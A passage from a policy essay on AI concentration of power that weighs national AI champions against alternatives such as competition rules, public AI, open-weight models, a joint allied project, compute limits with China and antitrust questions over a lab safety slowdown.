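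If power at home went unchecked, people would lose those freedoms first. Even if the economy grew and the armed forces were the strongest in the world, voters could no longer remove their leaders, and courts could no longer protect anyone those leaders disliked. A domestic ruler would also not need to invade, and the police, tax records and data centres would already be in place.

The comparison looks different to people in Taipei or Tallinn, who have more to fear from a neighbouring autocracy. An American lead in AI protects them as long as the United States is willing to use it for that purpose. But they cannot vote in American elections, and could do little about an American ruler who had escaped the checks at home. The worst outcome could be for such a ruler to have a decisive lead in AI, because no other democracy would then be strong enough to help Americans get their freedom back.

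Whether to support champions depends on how much a policy changes the dangers of foreign domination and of autocracy at home, not on which danger is greater. Suppose a policy cuts the chance of foreign domination from 6% to 5% and raises the chance of autocracy at home from 1% to 1.5%. It is worth adopting if foreign domination is at least half as bad as autocracy at home. If the policy instead raises the chance of autocracy from 1% to 3%, foreign domination would have to be at least twice as bad as autocracy. Foreign domination remains the likelier danger in both cases.

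Nobody has good estimates of how likely AI is to enable a coup in a rich democracy or to let an autocracy dominate other countries. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, and the United States is many times richer than that. But the rulers of those democracies depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials, so their record is a poor guide if AI removes that dependence. There is also little precedent for how an autocracy would behave with superior AI. The United States had the only nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to rule the world, but an autocracy might act differently, and AI might not be as decisive as a nuclear bomb.

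Waiting for more evidence will not help much. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. A year without a coup shifts the odds towards the first expert by a factor of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, so it would take 77 such years to double them. If the danger begins only when AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, years without a coup before then are even weaker evidence.

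## Other ways to keep a lead, from public AI to a joint allied project

A policy that kept most of the American lead without giving a few firms or officials much more power would be attractive, because no one knows much about how dangerous it would be to lose the lead or to concentrate power. Democracies need champions only if no such policy exists. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Pascal, offers two candidates, competition rules and public ownership, in reply to advocates of national champions. Others would attach conditions to state support, release models openly, build AI jointly with allies, or agree on limits with China.

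### Competition rules

Sitaraman and Pascal would regulate AI somewhat as American law once regulated railways. Congress barred railways from owning the coal they carried, because a railway with its own mine could overcharge other mines for transport. A similar separation in AI would stop the same company from designing chips, renting out compute and developing models. A milder rule would let a company do all three but require it to serve its own lab and outside labs on equal terms. Sitaraman and Pascal would also restrict foreign ownership, which could cost the labs some of the money they have raised in the Gulf.

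A separation would affect Google most, since it is in all three businesses. Suppose a cloud company charges outside labs 50% more than the same compute costs its own lab. An outside lab then gets two thirds as much compute for the same money, and its software progresses about 17% more slowly under Tadepalli's rule. Requiring equal prices would not remove that disadvantage, because whatever Google's lab pays Google's cloud stays inside Google. Splitting the lab from the cloud would remove it, but partly by making Google's former lab pay as much as everyone else. That lab would slow down, and the others would speed up only if the cloud companies then offered them lower prices or more chips.

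Equal access is also hard to define when chips are scarce. Anthropic reserves billions of dollars' worth of capacity in advance, while a start-up may want a thousand chips next month. A regulator would have to decide who waits and whether a discount for large orders counts as favouritism.

The best evidence for separation is the rise in invention after the 1984 break-up of the Bell System, though the gain in AI would probably be smaller. Supporters of large firms often cite Bell Labs, but Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T funded it from profits the government regulated.

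The Fable affair showed that the cloud companies have a considerable hold over the labs. The rules would weaken that hold, but they would also give a regulator a good deal of discretion. They could do the most harm to joint design, because Google's engineers can now plan a chip and the model that will run on it together. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much slower that work would go between separate companies. Equal access is the safer rule to try first, because splitting Google would risk damaging the only American company that does all three jobs well.

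### Public AI

Sitaraman and Pascal use "public AI" partly to mean that the government should own and run some of the industry alongside private companies. It would build data centres, train models, organise public data and hire its own engineers. They think existing programmes rely too much on the companies. The National AI Research Resource gives academics access to compute, but firms contribute much of it, and a contractor built the Defense Department's shared platform for developing AI.

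The main benefit of a public model would be independence from private labs. Sitaraman and Pascal point to Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. If a lab did something similar, a government could use its own model instead. Having that alternative would also help it negotiate lower prices. For example, an agency that already had a public model worth $7 billion a year would pay at most $3 billion a year for a private model worth $10 billion.

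A public lab at the frontier would need roughly $40 billion a year to match Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure, twelve times the federal budget for non-defence AI research. The $455 million that the Energy Department requested for its AI initiative in the 2025 budget would cover about four days of that spending. Staying two years behind would cost far less. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years.

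Switzerland has shown that a public body can work at that scale. In September 2025 two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, which they had trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

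Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, but a ministry could run it without asking any company's permission.

Staff would be harder to get than machines. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a "more affordable mission-driven staff", but federal salaries are usually capped at around $200,000, and private labs have offered leading researchers many millions. Some people would accept the lower pay, as physicists at the national laboratories do, but probably too few to keep a public lab at the frontier. Public funding is also unreliable. The government shutdown of late 2025 lasted 43 days, and an $875 million cluster with a four-year life would lose about $26 million in value if it sat idle for that long.

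Public AI would reduce the companies' power but increase the government's. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and go to court, while a public lab that reported to the president would struggle to do either. A public model a year or two behind the frontier, under an independent board, would keep much of the bargaining benefit with less risk of government abuse.

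### State support with conditions

The government could also keep supporting private firms but require open competition for contracts, at least two suppliers, published terms and independent oversight. NASA did some of this when it needed a spacecraft to carry astronauts, awarding Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion in 2014. SpaceX, the newer company, flew its first crew in 2020. Boeing didn't fly one until 2024, and its capsule had so much trouble that the two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule. If NASA had backed only Boeing, the more established company, it would have depended on Russian rockets for years longer.

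NASA was the main customer and could specify exactly what it wanted, which is harder with AI. But keeping a second supplier need not cost much. If an agency gets $10 billion a year of value from the best model and would get $9 billion from the next best, splitting its work evenly between them costs it $500 million a year. In return, it can switch quickly if one lab fails or overcharges. Evidence from Chinese industry also favors supporting more than one firm, because support worked better there when more firms received it. Each firm would still need enough to train a competitive model.

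Oversight could cause more delay. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for aircraft. A test that delayed each release by a month would use up at least a quarter of a three- or four-month lead. Testing models during training would reduce the delay.

AI labs need the government's permission more than its money, so conditions on export licences and power-plant permits would work much better than conditions on contracts. But a president could also abuse those conditions most easily. To prevent this, Congress would have to write them into law, and courts would have to be willing to enforce them against officials as well as companies. A law requiring tests of every frontier model would also reach labs that want no government support.

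### Open-weight models

The government could pay for open-weight models, or require labs that receive support to publish their models' weights after a delay. Any company with enough chips could then run the models, and no lab could cut off its access or charge it more. Today, companies and allied governments that want this freedom mostly have to choose Chinese models.

Open weights would also narrow the gap between the AI that a few people can use privately and the AI that everyone else can use, and that gap matters a great deal for the risk of a coup. Some gap would remain, because a court or newspaper that downloaded a frontier model would still have to rent the hardware to run it, and a lab could keep its newest model to itself.

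Rivals can use open models too. In 2024 researchers linked to China's army published papers on a military intelligence tool they had built from one of Meta's Llama models, and DeepSeek used Llama as the base for some of its smaller reasoning models. How much this reduces the American lead depends on when labs publish their weights. A lab that published them the day it released a model would give away its whole lead. If it waited six months, Chinese labs would usually have something as good already, since they are now about three months behind.

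A delay would also protect the lab's income. Once the weights are public, other companies can sell the same model without having paid to train it, so immediate release would leave the lab less money to train its next one. A six-month delay would let the lab charge for the model while the model was still among the best.

Delaying a model's release does not solve the problem of misuse. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies if the model proves good at designing weapons. The extra harm is small if an equally capable Chinese model is already free to download, but Beijing could stop its labs from releasing such models. A sensible policy would therefore be to test each model before publishing its weights and keep the most dangerous ones closed, although only a few organizations would then control the most powerful models.

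### A joint allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies train frontier models together. They would order the next generation of chips in advance and build a cluster in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Licensed companies and agencies in each member country could then adapt the resulting model and offer it to users. If this pilot succeeded, the partners would build larger clusters, and chip makers would sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. Private labs might then be unable to buy the hardware for frontier training, even without a ban on it.

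Belfield compares this allied project with a private one and a purely American state one, ranking them by judgement rather than measurement. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. It ranks second for security, behind the American state project, and last for feasibility.

The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, for which allies shared the costs while the United States stayed in charge. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to build the aircraft in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. An AI project on that schedule would finish too late for a race that ends within three years. Strict security would slow it further, because researchers would have to accept intrusive vetting and work in windowless rooms without their phones,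 and some would leave.

The argument for the project depends heavily on cost. Belfield expected that by 2030 the largest training runs might take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, on clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He argued that a company could pay for that only by risking its existence, so governments would have to help. But the largest technology companies expected to spend about $745 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Belfield also writes that significantly better algorithms would weaken the case, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

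Belfield concedes that the project might reduce the number of frontier efforts from about four to one. If the four were equal, the HHI would rise from 2,500 to 10,000. The project would therefore share the main danger of a single champion, though allied governments would provide an additional check. They would know when a large training run was starting, which would make it harder for an American president to misuse the project in secret. The Netherlands could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines, and Taiwan could withhold chips. But Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, and Taiwan depends on American protection, so the allies might not dare to use this leverage. A single project makes more sense in theory if racing is very dangerous, but this weakness would remain.

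### Agreed limits with China

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, neither would need champions as much. They could, for example, cap the number of operations in a training run and inspect large data centres. According to The Cairo Review, a dialogue on governing frontier models was under discussion at the presidential summit in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Mythos. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has suggested using the American lead to build an international body like the agency that inspects nuclear sites, possibly including China.

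Inspectors would need to know where the chips are. They could send a chip a coded message and time its reply, as Belfield describes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Designers could also build chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it. But China makes some of its own chips, and each country would worry that the other had tampered with the hardware.

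Better algorithms would gradually undermine a cap. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips like those in Colossus, running at 40% of their peak speed. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, the same result would take about 134 chips after three years and about four after five. Inspectors could find 29,000 chips in one place, but they could not find four. A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, because labs need compute for experiments, but Rendall and colleagues still expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. If they are right, a cap would only delay superintelligence, and the two governments would need to use that time well.

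Such a cap could reduce concentration at home. Dozens of companies could afford the largest permitted run, and the biggest firms would gain less from owning more chips. But the government would have to monitor every large data centre, and officials who could approve or forbid particular runs would have considerable power over the labs.

The agreement would deliberately slow American AI, so its value depends on whether China would keep to it. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on safety might succeed even if limits fail, because no country wants a rival to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised launches of nuclear weapons. Sharing a method for keeping AI under control could help in the same way, as long as it did not also make the other side's models much more capable.

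### Safety cooperation among the labs

American labs could cooperate on safety without merging or waiting for Beijing, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Felstead (2026) warned in June that these limits might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. He wanted the government to help mediate and to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman supported the slowdown and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, Lehane confirmed that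 OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They do not claim that the companies' worries about safety are fake.

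Sincere worries may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The consumers still have to prove that the labs agreed to slow down, rather than each deciding to separately, and that the agreement harmed subscribers. The labs' several weeks of joint work could have been about testing methods rather than speed. But the plaintiffs want triple damages, which might make company lawyers cautious even if the case is weak. If ten million subscribers had each lost $5 a month for a year, triple damages would come to $1.8 billion.

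Much joint safety work may not need an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks several existing routes already offer labs some protection. Regulators could also issue guidance, as the Justice Department and the FTC did in 2014 when they announced that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Regulators could similarly tell AI labs that they may exchange test results and warnings about dangerous behaviour, but not prices or release dates.

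Guidance would not be enough for an agreement to slow down, which restricts competition much more directly. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the Trump administration has been similarly suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that racing for profit is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The suspicion has some basis, because if every lab halves its speed, a competitor three months behind needs six months to reach the leader's present position, which gives the leader longer to profit from each advance.

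China's labs would not be bound by an American agreement. If they kept their present speed while American labs halved theirs, a three-month lead would disappear in six months. Chinese labs might slow down too if they depend heavily on copying American advances, but counting on that would be unwise.

A merged lab could slow down without violating the ban on agreements between competitors, because it would have no competitor to agree with. A law that set the same limits for every lab would have the same advantage, since the labs would be obeying Congress rather than an agreement among themselves, and voters could see the terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for such legislation.

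### How the policies depend on the four premises

The table compares the champion policy with the six alternatives. "Needed" means the case for a policy largely fails if the premise is false.

| Policy | A lead brings decisive power | Only a few firms can lead | Support and lenient antitrust lengthen the lead | Concentration at home is the lesser danger, or institutions can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
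| National champions | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Competition rules | Not needed | Not needed, and less true if newcomers get compute | Conflicts with lenient antitrust | Not needed, though regulators gain power |
| Public AI | Not needed | Not needed, but high costs favour a public model behind the frontier | Not needed | Institutions must check the government |
| Support with conditions | Not needed | At least two firms must be able to compete | Support must help, but antitrust can stay strict | Courts must enforce the conditions |
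| Open-weight models | Not needed, and immediate release is risky if true | Not needed, since many can use what a few train | Not needed, and early release shortens the lead | Not needed, since access spreads |
| Joint allied project | Mostly needed | Needed | Pooling must work better than rivalry | Needed, with allies as an extra check |
| Limits with China | Not needed, but a decisive lead makes cheating more tempting | Not needed, and less true under a cap | Not needed | Institutions must check the officials who monitor compute |
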